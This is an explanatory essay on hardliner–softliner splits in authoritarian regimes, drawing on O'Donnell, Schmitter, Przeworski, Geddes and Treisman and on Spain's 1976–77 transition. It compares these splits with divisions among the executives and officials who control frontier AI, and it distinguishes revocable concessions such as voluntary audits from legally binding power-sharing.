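# Splits inside AI developers and governments compared with softliners and hardliners in authoritarian regimes

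## What are softliners and hardliners?

Political scientists use the terms "hardliners" and "softliners" for two factions inside a dictatorship. Hardliners want to keep outsiders from sharing power and will accept heavy losses to do so. Softliners belong to the same ruling group, often with the same record of repression, but have concluded that it must open up or bargain, usually with their own future in mind. The terms come from the study of democratization, or how countries leave authoritarian rule, where many scholars trace the first step out of a dictatorship to a quarrel among its rulers. A few companies and governments now control the most capable AI systems. If closed groups tend to open from within, disagreements inside those companies and governments might be the first step toward sharing that control more widely.

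Guillermo O'Donnell and Philippe Schmitter gave the vocabulary its standard form in *Transitions from Authoritarian Rule* (1986), which drew conclusions from a project at the Woodrow Wilson International Center for Scholars, a research institute in Washington. Between 1979 and 1981 the center held conferences on countries in Latin America and Southern Europe that had left authoritarian rule, were leaving it or might soon do so. The European cases were Italy, Spain, Portugal, Greece and Turkey, and the Latin American ones included Argentina, Bolivia, Brazil, Chile, Peru and Uruguay. The sample was small and uneven. Italy's transition was more than thirty years old, and General Pinochet still ruled Chile when the book came out. The participants were also not detached from the subject. O'Donnell had run a research center in Buenos Aires under military rule, where both the military and left-wing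 guerrillas threatened him, according to Biekart (2015) in *Guillermo O'Donnell's 'Thoughtful Wishing' about Democracy and Regime Change*. He and Schmitter wrote that they had no theory to test at either the start or the end of the project.

### Two factions in one regime

A regime is the group that holds power in a state, together with the rules by which it does so. O'Donnell and Schmitter define hardliners as those within an authoritarian regime who believe that authoritarian rule can and should continue. Some reject democracy outright, while others will put up a democratic facade but keep the old hierarchy intact. Many officials side with the hardliners only to keep their posts and their share of the spoils, and if they were the only obstacle, ending the regime would mostly be a matter of buying them out. The core hardliners, who see democracy as a disease and themselves as the cure, are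 harder to deal with and are likely to go on plotting coups after a democracy exists.

Softliners are defined by a change of mind. In the first phase of a dictatorship they may be indistinguishable from hardliners, just as ready to use repression and to tolerate the security police's arbitrary acts. They become softliners as they increasingly realize that the regime they helped set up will, in the foreseeable future, need some kind of vote to show that people consent to it. They also believe that if the regime waits too long to restore certain freedoms, it won't be able to win that consent.

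A softliner doesn't have to like democracy. Some are ready to retire on what they gained in power. Others want a small opening that leaves them in office, and still others hope to win elections. In *Transitions to Democracy and Democratic Consolidation*, a review of the early literature, Mainwaring (1989) saw few true democrats among the rulers who began to open their regimes. Those who considered real elections tended to assume they would win.

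The labels "softliner" and "hardliner" describe how people act at a particular moment. O'Donnell and Schmitter base them on what people do when they face a choice, and warn in a note against attaching them permanently to any person, group or institution.

Softliners also face a problem of timing. Rulers would have the most control over an opening if they began it while the economy was growing and the regime could hope to turn its success into votes. But that is when softliners find it hardest to persuade their colleagues, or even themselves, that anything needs to change. So the regimes in the sample mostly waited until they were in trouble. This was true even of the two economic successes. Spain faced the question of who would follow Franco, and in Brazil the armed forces had split into factions while some of their leaders worried about the growth of the security apparatus.

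From these cases O'Donnell and Schmitter drew their best-known claim, that every transition begins, directly or indirectly, because of important divisions within the regime, chiefly the shifting one between hardliners and softliners. The link was more direct in some cases than in others. In Spain and Brazil, senior figures decided to open up while the opposition was weak and disorganized. In Portugal, middle-ranking officers began the transition, and street crowds quickly pushed them further than they had planned. In Greece, in Peru, and in Argentina around 1970, strong civilian opposition heavily influenced the decision to open up, and softliners needed several putsches and purges before they held enough posts to carry it out.

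O'Donnell and Schmitter also argue that opponents alone cannot force a transition on a regime that remains united and is both able and willing to repress them. In that case, they think the likely outcomes are that the regime survives or that armed revolution breaks out. Scholars still dispute how well their central claim fits later cases. In *Reflections on 'Transitology'*, Schmitter recalls that neither he nor O'Donnell imagined the almost seventy regime changes that followed.

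Mainwaring accepts that a regime must split before it can open, but he adds that the split need not be about opening. Rulers may disagree about whether to protect national industry from foreign trade, for example, while all of them want to stay in power. The dispute weakens them, opponents mobilize, and some rulers start to favor opening only after that. He cites Argentina between 1969 and 1973 as an example. On this account, softliners can result from the regime's decay as well as contribute to it.

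### Liberalization and democratization

Softliners usually set out to liberalize, which means loosening control in ways that the rulers grant and can withdraw. O'Donnell and Schmitter define liberalization as making effective certain rights that protect people from arbitrary or illegal acts. Individual rights include habeas corpus, privacy of the home and of letters, a fair trial, and freedom of movement and speech. Group rights include the freedom to associate, to publish without censorship, and to criticize policy without punishment.

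Democratization extends the principle of citizenship to political institutions. Under this principle, people are treated as equals in making collective choices, and those who carry out the choices answer to them. In practice, this means at least secret ballots, universal adult suffrage, regular elections, competition between parties, freedom for associations to organize and be heard, and an accountable executive.

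A ruler who lets newspapers criticize him has liberalized, but he has given up no authority if he can close them next month. O'Donnell and Schmitter warn that liberalization without accountability is "easily manipulated and retracted at the convenience of those in government." They call a regime that liberalizes this way a *dictablanda*, a pun on *dictadura*, the Spanish word for dictatorship, that replaces *dura* (hard) with *blanda* (soft). Its counterpart is the *democradura*, a limited democracy that holds elections but restricts the freedoms of some groups or keeps certain issues away from elected representatives.

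The two processes reinforce each other. Once a few people have used a new freedom and gone unpunished, others dare to do the same, and the practice becomes harder to suppress. In every country in the sample that reached democracy, some liberalization came first, though in Portugal and Greece the two almost coincided. But Mainwaring notes that some liberalizations end in renewed repression.

### Moderates, radicals and pacts

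The opposition is also divided, into moderates, who will accept a compromise with the rulers, and radicals, often called maximalists in this literature, who will not. O'Donnell's original scheme also included opportunists, former supporters of the regime who turn against it late and hope to gain by doing so. Adam Przeworski, whose models of these bargains became influential, sorted the four main groups by their attitude to risk. In *Some Problems in the Study of the Transition to Democracy*, he describes softliners and moderates as averse to risk, and hardliners and maximalists as hardly responsive to it.

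That gives softliners and moderates something in common, and many people think radicals can spoil it. An analysis from the European Institute of the Mediterranean, IEMed (2014), argues that maximalist demands or violence strengthen the hardliners against the moderates in the regime. O'Donnell and Schmitter are less sure that keeping quiet helps. When a hardline coup seems near, they advise the opposition to spread and step up its activity, because hardliners then have more to lose by repressing it. They make exceptions for widespread violence and for threats to a few things that even mild rulers will fight for, including the army's chain of command and private property.

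When softliners and moderates come to terms, they may form a pact, a negotiated agreement in which rulers give up some power in return for guarantees. A guarantee protects a party after it has given up power, for example through an amnesty, a veto or reserved seats in a parliament. In the book's wider sense, each side guarantees that it will not threaten what the other regards as vital. In a typical bargain with a military government, the officers would restore basic rights and tolerate some public argument over policy. In return, their opponents would refrain from violence, from pressing too soon for the right to govern, and from seeking punishment for the officers' past "excesses".

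A small number of leaders negotiate pacts, sometimes in secret, and the terms often keep outsiders away from decisions. O'Donnell and Schmitter therefore describe pacts as moving a country toward democracy by undemocratic means. They thought a pact improved the odds of a transition where the parties could reach one, but not that every transition needed one. Guarantees of impunity troubled them most. In Spain, where the worst repression was decades old, even the Communist leader Santiago Carrillo asked people not to dig around in the past. Where the crimes were recent and the armed forces had committed them as an institution, as in Argentina, O'Donnell and Schmitter thought trials were the "least worst" course, despite the enormous risks. Other guarantees cause difficulties later. *Democratic Consolidation*, a paper from the University of Notre Dame's Kellogg Institute, points out that a country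 that wants a secure democracy very often has to undo arrangements that reassured the old rulers during the transition.

### Who controls frontier AI

Frontier AI means the most capable AI systems of the day. A handful of companies, mostly in the United States and China, build these systems, and inside each company a few executives decide what to train, what to release and on what terms. A board of directors can usually dismiss those executives, though Sam Altman returned as OpenAI's chief executive days after its board dismissed him in November 2023. Governments also have some control. They can restrict exports, buy systems for their armies and intelligence services, and set conditions that a company must meet before a release. These executives, directors and officials are the controllers of frontier AI.

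Outsiders are said to have little means of forcing their way into a united regime, so someone who wants the people who control AI to share that control might look for softliners among them. Insiders also know things that outsiders do not, and the controllers depend on insiders' work. The comparison with authoritarian regimes is limited, since a company cannot jail its critics, it is subject to laws and competition, and its staff can resign. The word "softliner" can also mislead, because someone can be cautious without believing that others should have a say. An executive who wants to go slowly and test more may still intend to make all the decisions himself.

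### Concessions and power-sharing

A concession is a policy change that the controllers make under pressure and can reverse by themselves. Power-sharing gives someone outside the controlling group a right to make or veto decisions, and the controllers cannot revoke that right alone. This distinction resembles the one between liberalization and democratization, but power-sharing requires less than democratization does. It can exist without elections or equality among citizens, as long as at least one outsider has such a right.

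Suppose a company's safety staff, who look for dangers in its systems and try to reduce them, persuade it to promise an outside audit of every new model before release. The promise is sincere. In the second audit, the auditors find a serious flaw, and the company delays the model for three months to fix it. Then a rival releases a better model. The chief executive announces that audits will now take place after release, the auditors object, and the company lets their contract lapse at the end of the year. The company has broken no law. The auditors had influence only while the company chose to listen, and the promise was always a concession it could withdraw, even during the three months when it worked.

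Now suppose that a law forbids the release of any model above a certain capability unless an auditor signs, and that an independent agency appoints the auditor for a fixed term. The tests may be the same. If the rival pulls ahead and the auditor refuses to sign, the chief executive can argue, go to court or lobby the legislature to change the law, and he may eventually succeed. Because he cannot lawfully release the model on his own decision, this is power-sharing even if the auditor never uses the veto.

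Real arrangements will often be harder to classify. A voluntary promise can become hard to break, much as new freedoms can become hard to revoke in a liberalizing dictatorship, for instance if large customers start to insist on the audits. A legal veto can mean little if the company picks and pays the auditor. Government officials are controllers too, so if a minister can waive the law with a signature, the auditor's veto binds the company but not the state. Restraint, a limit on the speed or use of AI, does not show whether anyone outside shares control. A company can shelve a model for a year, perhaps more than any auditor would have asked, without giving anyone else a say.

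## How does a split among rulers lead to shared power?

Most quarrels among rulers don't change who holds power. One side backs down, or the ruler dismisses a few people and carries on. Adam Przeworski, a political scientist who took part in the Wilson Center project, built two models that help explain why some quarrels do change it. One, from his paper for the project, concerns when an insider risks breaking with the ruling group. The other, from his book *Democracy and the Market* (1991), concerns which allies the dissenters choose. Both models use game theory, in which each player's best choice depends on what the others choose.

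### When does an insider break ranks?

Przeworski considers a member of the ruling group, such as a minister or general, who must decide whether to join a planned move to open up the regime. The move succeeds if enough insiders take part. If he joins and too few others do, he can expect what Przeworski calls "highly unpleasant consequences." If enough others do, he can expect a reward. Staying loyal lets him keep his share of power if the move fails, but puts him on the losing side if it succeeds. Joining too early is as dangerous as joining too late, and his decision may depend less on his opinion of democracy than on how many colleagues he expects to join.

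An example with invented numbers, not Przeworski's, shows how this works. Suppose joining is worth 3 to the minister if the move succeeds and −5 if it fails, while staying loyal is worth −1 if the move succeeds and 0 if it fails. If the chance of success is *p*, joining is worth 3*p* − 5(1 − *p*), or 8*p* − 5, on average, and staying loyal is worth −*p*. Joining is better when 8*p* − 5 is greater than −*p*, which means *p* is above 5/9, or about 56 percent. At even odds the minister stays loyal, even though joining a successful move is the outcome he would like best.

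If the ruler publicly and severely punishes an earlier plotter, the minister's payoff from a failed plot might fall from −5 to −10. Joining is then worth 13*p* − 10, and he needs a chance of success above 10/14, or about 71 percent. He is much harder to recruit, although his views haven't changed. If the payoff from failure were only −2, perhaps because he could retire abroad on his savings, any chance better than one in three would be enough. If the plotters promise that nobody will suffer for having stayed loyal, the payoff from staying loyal when the plot succeeds rises from −1 to 0. With failure at the original −5, this raises the threshold from 5/9 to 5/8. The promise may calm the hardliners, but it also makes it safer for waverers to wait.

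The chance of success depends on how many others join, and they are all making the same calculation. In a cabinet of ten ministers, for example, one might be willing to move against the ruler alone, another once one colleague has, a third once two have, and so on up to the most timid, who waits for the other nine. When the boldest minister moves, all ten end up joining. But if the minister who was waiting for one colleague waits for two instead, nobody follows the boldest minister, and the ruler dismisses him. Asking every minister about democracy beforehand would not have revealed this difference.

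Hermansson (1992), in *Democratization of Eastern Europe*, used the sociologist Mark Granovetter's threshold model to explain why the crowds in Leipzig and Prague grew with each demonstration in 1989. A small drop in the risk of protesting could have lowered many people's thresholds slightly and turned a movement of a few committed dissidents into one that included most of the population. He thought this was also why the protesters were as surprised as the regime.

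For the same reason, Przeworski treats many supposed causes of regime change as signals. When the founder of a regime is dying or the economy is heading for a crisis, each insider has reason to think his colleagues may be about to defect, which makes waiting more dangerous. A rumor can have the same effect. Insiders' behavior can change very quickly even if their interests don't, so knowing what each one favors is a poor guide to who will defect. OpenAI's employees faced a similar calculation in November 2023, when they had to decide whether to sign a letter demanding Altman's return.

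People act on what they believe the odds are. Collier and Norden (1992), in *Strategic Choice Models of Political Change in Latin America*, contrast the politician with a casino gambler, who can calculate his chances exactly. A politician has to rely on impressions, which other people have every reason to manipulate, sometimes by outright deception. Some recruits also matter far more than others, such as business owners, who have leverage out of proportion to their numbers, and soldiers, who have guns.

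The model explains little when nobody has organized an alternative to the regime. Przeworski argues that isolated individuals then have no real choice to make, and that the regime won't collapse however many of them dislike it. Collier and Norden describe the calculation in such periods as frozen. Cautious insiders see no chance of success, so they do nothing, which keeps the chance at zero.

### Why do softliners stay with the hardliners?

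Even if enough insiders join a move to open the regime, they may stop well short of sharing power. The game in *Democracy and the Market* (Przeworski 1991) concerns the later move from opening to shared power. The book's chapter *Transitions to democracy* describes the task as reaching democracy without getting killed by the people who have weapons or starved by the people who control the economy. Each group has to find the result tolerable, or at least better than fighting.

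The game has four players: hardliners, softliners (whom Przeworski calls "reformers"), moderates and radicals. The hardliners and radicals have no real decision to make, since both will hold out for what they want. The softliners can stay with the hardliners or turn to the moderates. The moderates can join the radicals in trying to bring down the whole regime, or they can deal with the softliners. These choices produce four outcomes. The table gives one plausible set of rankings, from 4 for the best to 1 for the worst. The numbers show only the order of preference.

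| Softliners side with | Moderates side with | Outcome | Softliners' ranking | Moderates' ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hardliners | Radicals | The old regime survives unchanged | 2 | 1 |
| Hardliners | Softliners | The regime survives and makes concessions | 4 | 2 |
| Moderates | Radicals | Democracy without guarantees | 1 | 4 |
| Moderates | Softliners | Democracy with guarantees | 3 | 3 |

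With these rankings, softliners do better siding with the hardliners whatever the moderates do. If the moderates have joined the radicals, the softliners prefer helping to defend the old regime (ranked 2) to a democracy that offers them no protection (1). If the moderates want a deal, the softliners prefer making some concessions and keeping their jobs (4) to sharing power under guarantees (3). The moderates expect the softliners to stay with the hardliners, so they accept the concessions, which they prefer to an unchanged regime.

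The game therefore ends in liberalization, not shared power, and the softliners have used the opposition's pressure to win an argument with their own colleagues. They may sincerely want a freer country, but would most like one in which they remain in charge.

Softliners will choose differently only if they expect to do better under democracy. Suppose they believe they could win elections, or at least hold a solid share of seats, as long as the new rules protected them. They now value democracy with guarantees at 4 and a regime that makes concessions at 3. That preference is necessary for a deal but not sufficient. Once the softliners have broken with the hardliners, the moderates are tempted to drop them and join the radicals, because the moderates still prefer democracy without guarantees to every other outcome. The softliners foresee this and stay with the hardliners. The moderates then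 settle for concessions, which makes them look like safe partners again, and the softliners are tempted to rejoin them. No combination of choices is stable, because someone always wants to switch.

Hermansson found the same cycle when he modeled Przeworski's account of liberalization as a game between a regime and an opposition. Both sides would do well if the opposition could commit itself to a deal first. Softliners would join the moderates if they were certain the moderates would keep the deal, and the moderates would get democracy with guarantees instead of only concessions. Hermansson thought such an agreement was not very realistic and expected the regime to keep its monopoly on power.

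He may have been too pessimistic, because the moderates' preferences can also change. If they fear that a democracy without guarantees would provoke a coup within a year, or that the radicals would push them aside, they may come to prefer a democracy with guarantees. Both sides then rank the same outcome first, and neither gains by switching. The threat of force from the hardliners and of mass protest from the radicals would then help sustain the bargain, although neither group wants it.

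### What makes a guarantee believable?

Guarantees can work only if people expect them to last. In a later theory by Jennifer Gandhi and Przeworski, a dictator offers seats in a legislature to groups that might otherwise rebel, and the seats are valuable because they bring influence over policy. *Credible Power Sharing and the Longevity of Authoritarian Rule* (2008) objects that once a rival has taken his seat and given up the idea of rebelling, the dictator can ignore him or take the seat away. A rival who expects this has as much reason to conspire with a seat as without one. Softliners have the same worry about the opposition, since an amnesty is worth little if the next government can repeal it after the officers have returned to barracks.

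Przeworski argues that the parties to a transition should bargain over institutions that make some results more likely than others, rather than over the results themselves. He calls this an institutional compromise, as opposed to a substantive one. In his example, nobody in a democracy can guarantee the rich that the top rate of income tax will never go above 53 percent, because the party leaders who promised this could change their minds or lose the next election.

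He illustrates it with Sweden, where politicians negotiated over the right to vote between 1902 and 1907. The Conservatives had realized they could not avoid some extension of the vote, so they asked for proportional representation, which they thought would prevent the Liberals or the Social Democrats from winning a majority. One Conservative, Bishop Gottfrid Billing, said he would rather have a wider suffrage with stronger guarantees than a narrower one with weaker guarantees. The Social Democrats wanted as many voters as possible and preferred to keep single-member districts, where the candidate with the most votes wins. They gave way on proportional representation but refused run-offs, which would have helped the Liberals win second-round votes. Each party worked out how the rules would affect its own chances, and none got a promise about policy.

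A voting system is harder to take back than a promise about taxes because many people soon hold seats under it and will defend it. But such rules can also protect too much. Przeworski observed that democratic institutions can protect private ownership of factories and land almost completely, and that no democracy had ever produced an electoral mandate for socialism. This may reassure softliners and their allies, but radicals will see it as proof that the moderates gave up what they were all fighting for.

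### Why do outside allies matter?

Przeworski argues that the first critical threshold in a transition comes when some group inside the ruling bloc looks for support outside it. He bases this partly on history. Most of the dictatorships he knew of had stayed united and fallen only in a foreign or civil war. Where there had been some prospect of an opening, part of the ruling group had sought support from people the regime had shut out of politics.

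While an argument stays within the regime, the ruler can settle it by reshuffling posts or adopting part of the softliners' program, and he can undo either one later. Softliners who turn to the trade unions, the church or a banned party bring in people whose positions the ruler did not give them and may not be able to take away. These allies improve the softliners' odds of success, which draws in waverers. After a deal, they can also strike or march if the rulers break it.

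Softliners cannot count on controlling their new partners. According to Przeworski, a wave of mobilization often follows the first signal and includes many groups that nobody in the regime had invited. Some pressure from these groups may help, because moderates have little to bargain with when there are no radicals behind them. In Hermansson's reading of Przeworski, a regime becomes more willing to compromise as the opposition becomes more inclined to confront it.

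*The Implications of Prior Regime Type for Transition Paths and Consolidation Tasks* adds two conditions for a real four-player game. Softliners need enough autonomy to negotiate both strategy and tactics with the opposition over time. The moderates need an organization, some power, and followers who will accept the agreements their leaders sign. Many dictatorships meet neither condition. Under sultanistic rule, as scholars call it, the ruler treats the state as his personal property. Senior officials owe their importance to their place on his personal staff, and one who negotiated independently would soon lose that place. The work finds full four-player pacts possible in only two of the four types of undemocratic regime it distinguishes. It also warns against treating pacts as the normal route back to democracy, since they were part of only three of the eight paths that the political scientist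 Alfred Stepan had identified.

### Spain from 1976 to 1977

Spain is the usual example of a four-player pact. General Franco died in November 1975 after almost four decades in power. King Juan Carlos, his chosen successor, inherited a parliament, the Cortes, that had no opposition parties. He first kept Franco's last prime minister, Carlos Arias Navarro, who made little headway with a limited reform. In July 1976 the king replaced him with Adolfo Suárez. Few democrats expected much of Suárez, a 43-year-old who had been running the National Movement, the only political organization the regime allowed.

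Suárez proposed a Law for Political Reform to create a two-chamber parliament elected by universal suffrage. Franco's constitutional rules required the consent of the Cortes, so Suárez had to ask its members to abolish their own chamber. Conservative members bargained over the electoral system and secured limits on proportional representation, including a minimum number of seats for every province, which helped rural areas. The Cortes passed the law in November 1976 by 425 votes to 59.

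The tipping model suggests one reason why so many members voted to abolish their own seats. By November most of them probably expected the law to pass, and voting against it would have set them against the people who would hand out posts and candidacies. Some also expected to win seats in the new parliament, and others did what the government and the king wanted. The vote count does not show how many members had each motive.

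Until then, softliners had bargained with other members of the regime. Suárez now appealed directly to the public. In a referendum in December 1976, about 94 percent of those who voted approved the law, even though much of the opposition had called for abstention. The result gave him support that did not depend on the Cortes or the army, and in the following months he negotiated with opposition leaders over the terms of an election.

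The hardest question was whether to legalize the Communist Party, which many officers regarded as the enemy they had beaten in the civil war. Suárez met its leader, Carrillo, in secret in February 1977 and legalized the party in April. The navy minister resigned and senior generals objected publicly, but the army did not intervene. The Communists accepted the monarchy and the national flag. The generals saw Carrillo as about as radical as a politician could be, but he acted as a moderate in the game, which fits O'Donnell and Schmitter's advice to judge people by what they do when they face a choice.

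During the campaign, Suárez told voters that the future was not written, because only the people could write it. They voted on June 15, 1977, in Spain's first free election since 1936. Suárez's new coalition, the Union of the Democratic Centre, came first with about a third of the vote, ahead of the Socialists. A party led by former Franco ministers won about 8 percent. In October the new parliament passed an amnesty that covered both the regime's opponents and the officials who had persecuted them.

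The four-player game fits these events fairly well. Suárez and his allies had good reason to rank democracy with guarantees first, because they could expect to win elections under it, and they did. The opposition had good reason to accept the guarantees, because the army was intact and might have intervened. *The Implications of Prior Regime Type* describes the process as a negotiated reform that turned into a negotiated break with the old regime (*reforma pactada–ruptura pactada*). The break came with the election. Until then, Suárez's government controlled the timetable and could have slowed or stopped the reform. Afterwards, he had no majority in a parliament that was about to write a constitution, and he could not lawfully take back what he had given. A group of officers tried to reverse the transition by force in February 1981 and failed.

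Sharing political power left much else unchanged. Przeworski, writing soon after the election, was struck that Spain had become a democracy without even purging the political police, and with no discernible effect on who owned what. As far as he knew, income had not been redistributed either. He cited a survey of 3,000 Spaniards in which people who had been satisfied with Franco's government were also likely to be satisfied with the new one. He thought a transition might sometimes be possible only if such things were left as they were.

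Josep Colomer's *Transitions by Agreement* (1991) models the Spanish case with six groups of actors rather than four. He groups people by their strategies and their preferences among three options: continuing the regime, reforming it or breaking with it. He distinguishes an agreed reform within the ruling bloc from a controlled opening to the opposition, and both fit stages of what Suárez did. In his account, a pact becomes possible when the players would otherwise end up with a worse result than they could reach by cooperating.

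### Do the assumptions hold?

Both of Przeworski's models assume that players know what they want and roughly what each outcome would bring them. The four-player game also assumes that factions stay united long enough to make a choice. Game theorists, including Przeworski, have doubted all of these assumptions.

Hermansson asked whether a transition can count as a game if the players, their options and their payoffs change while it is under way, as they did in East Germany and Czechoslovakia in 1989. He treated the collapse as a switch from one game to another. At first everyone believes that the opposition would lose an open fight. Then, quite suddenly, everyone believes that the regime would lose, and the two sides exchange roles. He admitted that this might seem superficial, since it mostly amounts to claiming that people acted differently because they had come to want different things.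 He thought a better account would divide the regime into hawks, doves and a middle group whose behavior decides the outcome, with similar games inside the opposition.

In his simplest model, a stable compromise is possible only if both sides prefer it to ruling alone. He concluded that democracy requires convinced democrats, which would make shared power very rare. But a politician who expects to win elections and thinks ruling alone would require constant repression can rank the outcomes the same way as an idealist. Suárez's party had much to gain from an election, whatever its members believed about democracy.

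The assumption that everyone knows the payoffs is a bigger problem. Przeworski took it up in *Democratization Revisited*, a Social Science Research Council retrospective, with a simpler game between a dictator and an opposition. The dictator can leave things as they are or open the regime by offering some outsiders a limited role in return for their support. If he opens it, they can accept, which gives a broader dictatorship, or mobilize for more. If they mobilize, he has to repress them, which restores the old situation, or yield, which leads to a transition. The dictator likes a broader dictatorship best and a transition least. The opposition likes a transition best and the old situation least.

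This game can be solved by working backward from the last move. If the dictator is able to repress, he will do so when the opposition mobilizes. The opposition knows this and accepts the limited role, so he opens safely and gets his broader dictatorship. If he is unable to repress, the opposition will mobilize and win, and because he knows this, he never opens. Przeworski concluded that "if everybody knows everything, transition never occurs." He attributed the transitions that do occur largely to rulers' mistakes. Dictators believe they can open the regime slightly and then reverse course, and they expect to win the elections they hold. In 1989, a reform-minded Polish communist assured Przeworski that the party would take more than half the seats in a freely elected senate, but it won none.

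Spain shows that a transition can happen without a mistake by the rulers. The simpler game treats them as a single player who ranks a transition last, so it can happen only if that player makes a mistake. When the rulers are divided, a transition can be a disaster for some of them and help the careers of others. Suárez expected to do well in a free election, and he did. This is a reason to keep the four-player game despite its faults, but its outcome depends on how softliners rate their own prospects, which outsiders can rarely observe in advance.

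Neither model has made transitions predictable. Przeworski tried to forecast them statistically, using every economic, political and cultural measure he could find. According to the SSRC retrospective, his equations predicted the collapse of only two of the 49 dictatorships in his data that fell between 1950 and 1990.

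## How often did splits open real transitions?

The main studies of democratization cover dictatorships that ended or countries that became freer, so they can show how many transitions began with a split but not how many splits led to no transition. In these studies, O'Donnell and Schmitter's claim that every transition begins with divisions inside the regime fits well where the armed forces governed. It fits much less well in Africa and the former Soviet bloc.

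### Why officers leave and party officials stay

In *What Do We Know About Democratization After Twenty Years?* (1999), the political scientist Barbara Geddes compared 163 authoritarian regimes in 94 countries. She included regimes that lasted at least three years and were in power at any time since 1946, except monarchies and those in very small countries. She sorted them by who controls access to office. In a military regime a group of officers decides who will rule, and in a single-party regime a party does. In a personalist regime one leader controls access to office, even if he is a military officer or has founded a party. She classed some regimes as mixtures, such as Pinochet's Chile, which she put between military and personalist because the armed forces kept some influence.

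All of these regimes have factions, but Geddes expected quarrels among officers to be the most dangerous, because officers can leave government without losing too much. Drawing on research into many armies, she argues that most professional soldiers care more about the survival and effectiveness of the armed forces than about governing. They most fear one part of the army fighting another, so they want to be either all in power or all out of it.

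She models this as a game between a majority faction that prefers the barracks and a minority that prefers to govern. If both stay in the barracks, the majority gets 5 and the minority 4. If both govern, the figures are reversed. If the minority tries to seize power alone, it gets −20 and the majority gets 3, because the attempt weakens the army. The game has two stable outcomes, and neither faction can move from one to the other by itself. When a quarrel inside a military government threatens to divide the army, most officers would rather return to the barracks together. They usually keep their ranks, and nervous civilian governments often raise their budgets.

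Unlike military officers, party officials can't return to the barracks when they lose power. In Geddes's game for single-party regimes, the leader's faction gets 10 and its rivals get 8 when both hold office. If the leader excludes his rivals, his faction gets 9 and they get 3. If the party loses power, his faction gets at most 1, and the rivals get at most 5, as an opposition with some seats. Geddes calls this a stag hunt, after a hunt that fails if anyone leaves the circle. With her payoffs, though, each faction prefers office whatever the other does, so the only stable outcome is for both to hold office. The leader's faction also loses a little by excluding its rivals, which helps explain why established parties usually co-opt their critics. During a leadership fight, ordinary officials stay quiet and wait to see who wins.

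Insiders in a personalist regime have even less reason to break away. Most have no livelihood or following outside the regime, and if the ruler casts them out, they may face poverty, exile, prison or murder.

| | Military | Personalist | Single-party |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average time in power, for regimes that ended | 9 years | 15 years | 23 years |
| Share still in power in 1998 | 11% | 16% | 50% |
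| Average share that fell in any five years | 35% | 20% | 8% |
| Change in income per person in the year before the fall | +0.4% | −0.5% | −4% |
| Usual ending | Negotiation, sometimes after a bloodless coup | Coup, often with widespread violence | Few ended, apart from those that fell with the Soviet bloc |

These figures fit her argument. Military governments fell after ordinary economic disappointments, while single parties often survived disasters. All 14 military regimes in power just before the oil crisis of the late 1970s had fallen by 1988. Eighty-five percent of the single-party regimes that did not depend on a foreign power were still in place after a decade.

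Military rule also gave way to democracy more often than personalist rule did. Geddes found that 31 percent of transitions from military rule since 1945 led to stable, long-lived democracies, and another 43 percent led to democracies that were unstable, short-lived or closed to some groups. Only 16 percent of personalist breakdowns led to stable democracy, and 49 percent led to a new dictatorship. Countries under military rule were richer on average, which explains some but not all of the gap.

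Her classification may exaggerate the contrast. When a regime changed character, she usually classified it by its later and more stable period. A junta in which one general defeated his colleagues and took over therefore counts as personalist, so the military group contains a larger share of juntas in which nobody won. She also counted a single-party regime as finished only when the party had lost office. If holding free elections were enough to count as the end, the share surviving in 1998 would fall from 50 to 33 percent, though single-party regimes would still be much more durable.

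Geddes thought these differences explained why scholars of Latin America kept finding splits at the start of transitions and scholars of other regions did not. Most of the early cases involved military rule. For contrast, she cited a study of 42 African countries by Michael Bratton and Nicolas van de Walle, which found that rulers there resisted opening for as long as they could and that change more commonly came from below.

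### Choice and error

In Geddes's account, officers leave power knowingly. In *Democracy by mistake* (2020), Daniel Treisman asked how often rulers of any kind meant to give up power. He began with 316 episodes between 1800 and 2015 that met at least one of eight definitions of democratization. He dropped 46 that involved no identifiable reform and wrote a history of each of the other 270. He defines a mistake as a choice that gave the ruler worse odds than another available option. This includes sensible decisions based on false information but excludes reasonable gambles that failed.

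On average across the eight definitions, rulers deliberately chose democracy in 23 percent of cases and lost power without any clear error in 3 percent. In the other 74 percent, at least one mistake probably helped bring democracy about. The share of cases involving a mistake ranged from 67 to 85 percent depending on the definition, and it was higher in recent decades than in the nineteenth century.

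Treisman also tested five theories in which rulers share power on purpose, for instance to head off a revolution. At least one of them fitted 29 percent of cases on average. Compromise between deadlocked groups fitted the most, at 16 percent. The theory that a faction extends the vote to beat its rivals, which is the closest of the five to one side of a split deliberately opening the regime, fitted only about 5 percent.

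Splits nonetheless appear throughout Treisman's list of mistakes. In about 26 percent of cases the ruler needlessly alienated the army or security forces, and in 15 percent he drove away civilian supporters. In 8 percent, insiders or the ruler himself promoted someone who turned out to be a reformer or too weak to defend the regime. These categories overlap, and they can also overlap with bargaining. For example, Treisman counts even Spain as a mistake, because Franco trusted the men who later negotiated the end of his system.

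Treisman's figures are less certain than they look. Deciding that a ruler erred means judging how events would have gone otherwise, which is easier once people know he fell. An assistant who recoded 14 episodes from the same sources also found mistakes in 12 of them, which shows that the method is consistent but does not remove hindsight bias. Dictators who survive also make mistakes, but Treisman studied only successful democratizations, and he makes no general claim about causes. He does establish that few rulers set out to share power, so an outsider who waits for a farsighted faction to do so is relying on one of the less common routes to democracy.

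### Pressure from below

Stephan Haggard and Robert Kaufman asked instead how often the public forced rulers out. *Inequality and Regime Change* (Haggard and Kaufman 2012) examined transitions between 1980 and 2000 and found conflict over the distribution of wealth in 55 to 58 percent of them, using what they admit was a very generous definition. They later extended the data to 2008 with Terence Teo. *Distributive Conflict and Regime Change* (Haggard, Kaufman and Teo 2016) used two standard lists of transitions. It classed 42 of the 79 transitions on one list and 36 of the 73 on the other as driven by mass pressure, and the rest as led by elites.

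A case counted as driven by mass pressure only if economically disadvantaged people, or groups representing them, threatened the rulers' hold on office. The threat also had to remove the rulers or make repression so damaging to them that they compromised. Of the 42 cases on the longer list, the researchers marked 17 as open to another reading because the protesters were mostly middle class, had other grievances or depended on foreign pressure. That leaves 25 clear cases out of 79.

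Not all of the other half were caused by splits. Serbia in 2000 counts as elite-led because the crowds were protesting against fraud and not inequality, even though a general strike and an uprising in Belgrade forced Slobodan Milošević to accept that he had lost an election. Czechoslovakia in 1989 also counts as elite-led. The three researchers also divided the elite-led cases by path. In 15, rival elites pushed the rulers out and then opened the system. In 18, the rulers began the change themselves, and in 20 they respected constitutional limits or elections that they had put in place. The 15 are the closest these studies come to a count of transitions that began with a split among the rulers, but some of the rivals came from outside the government.

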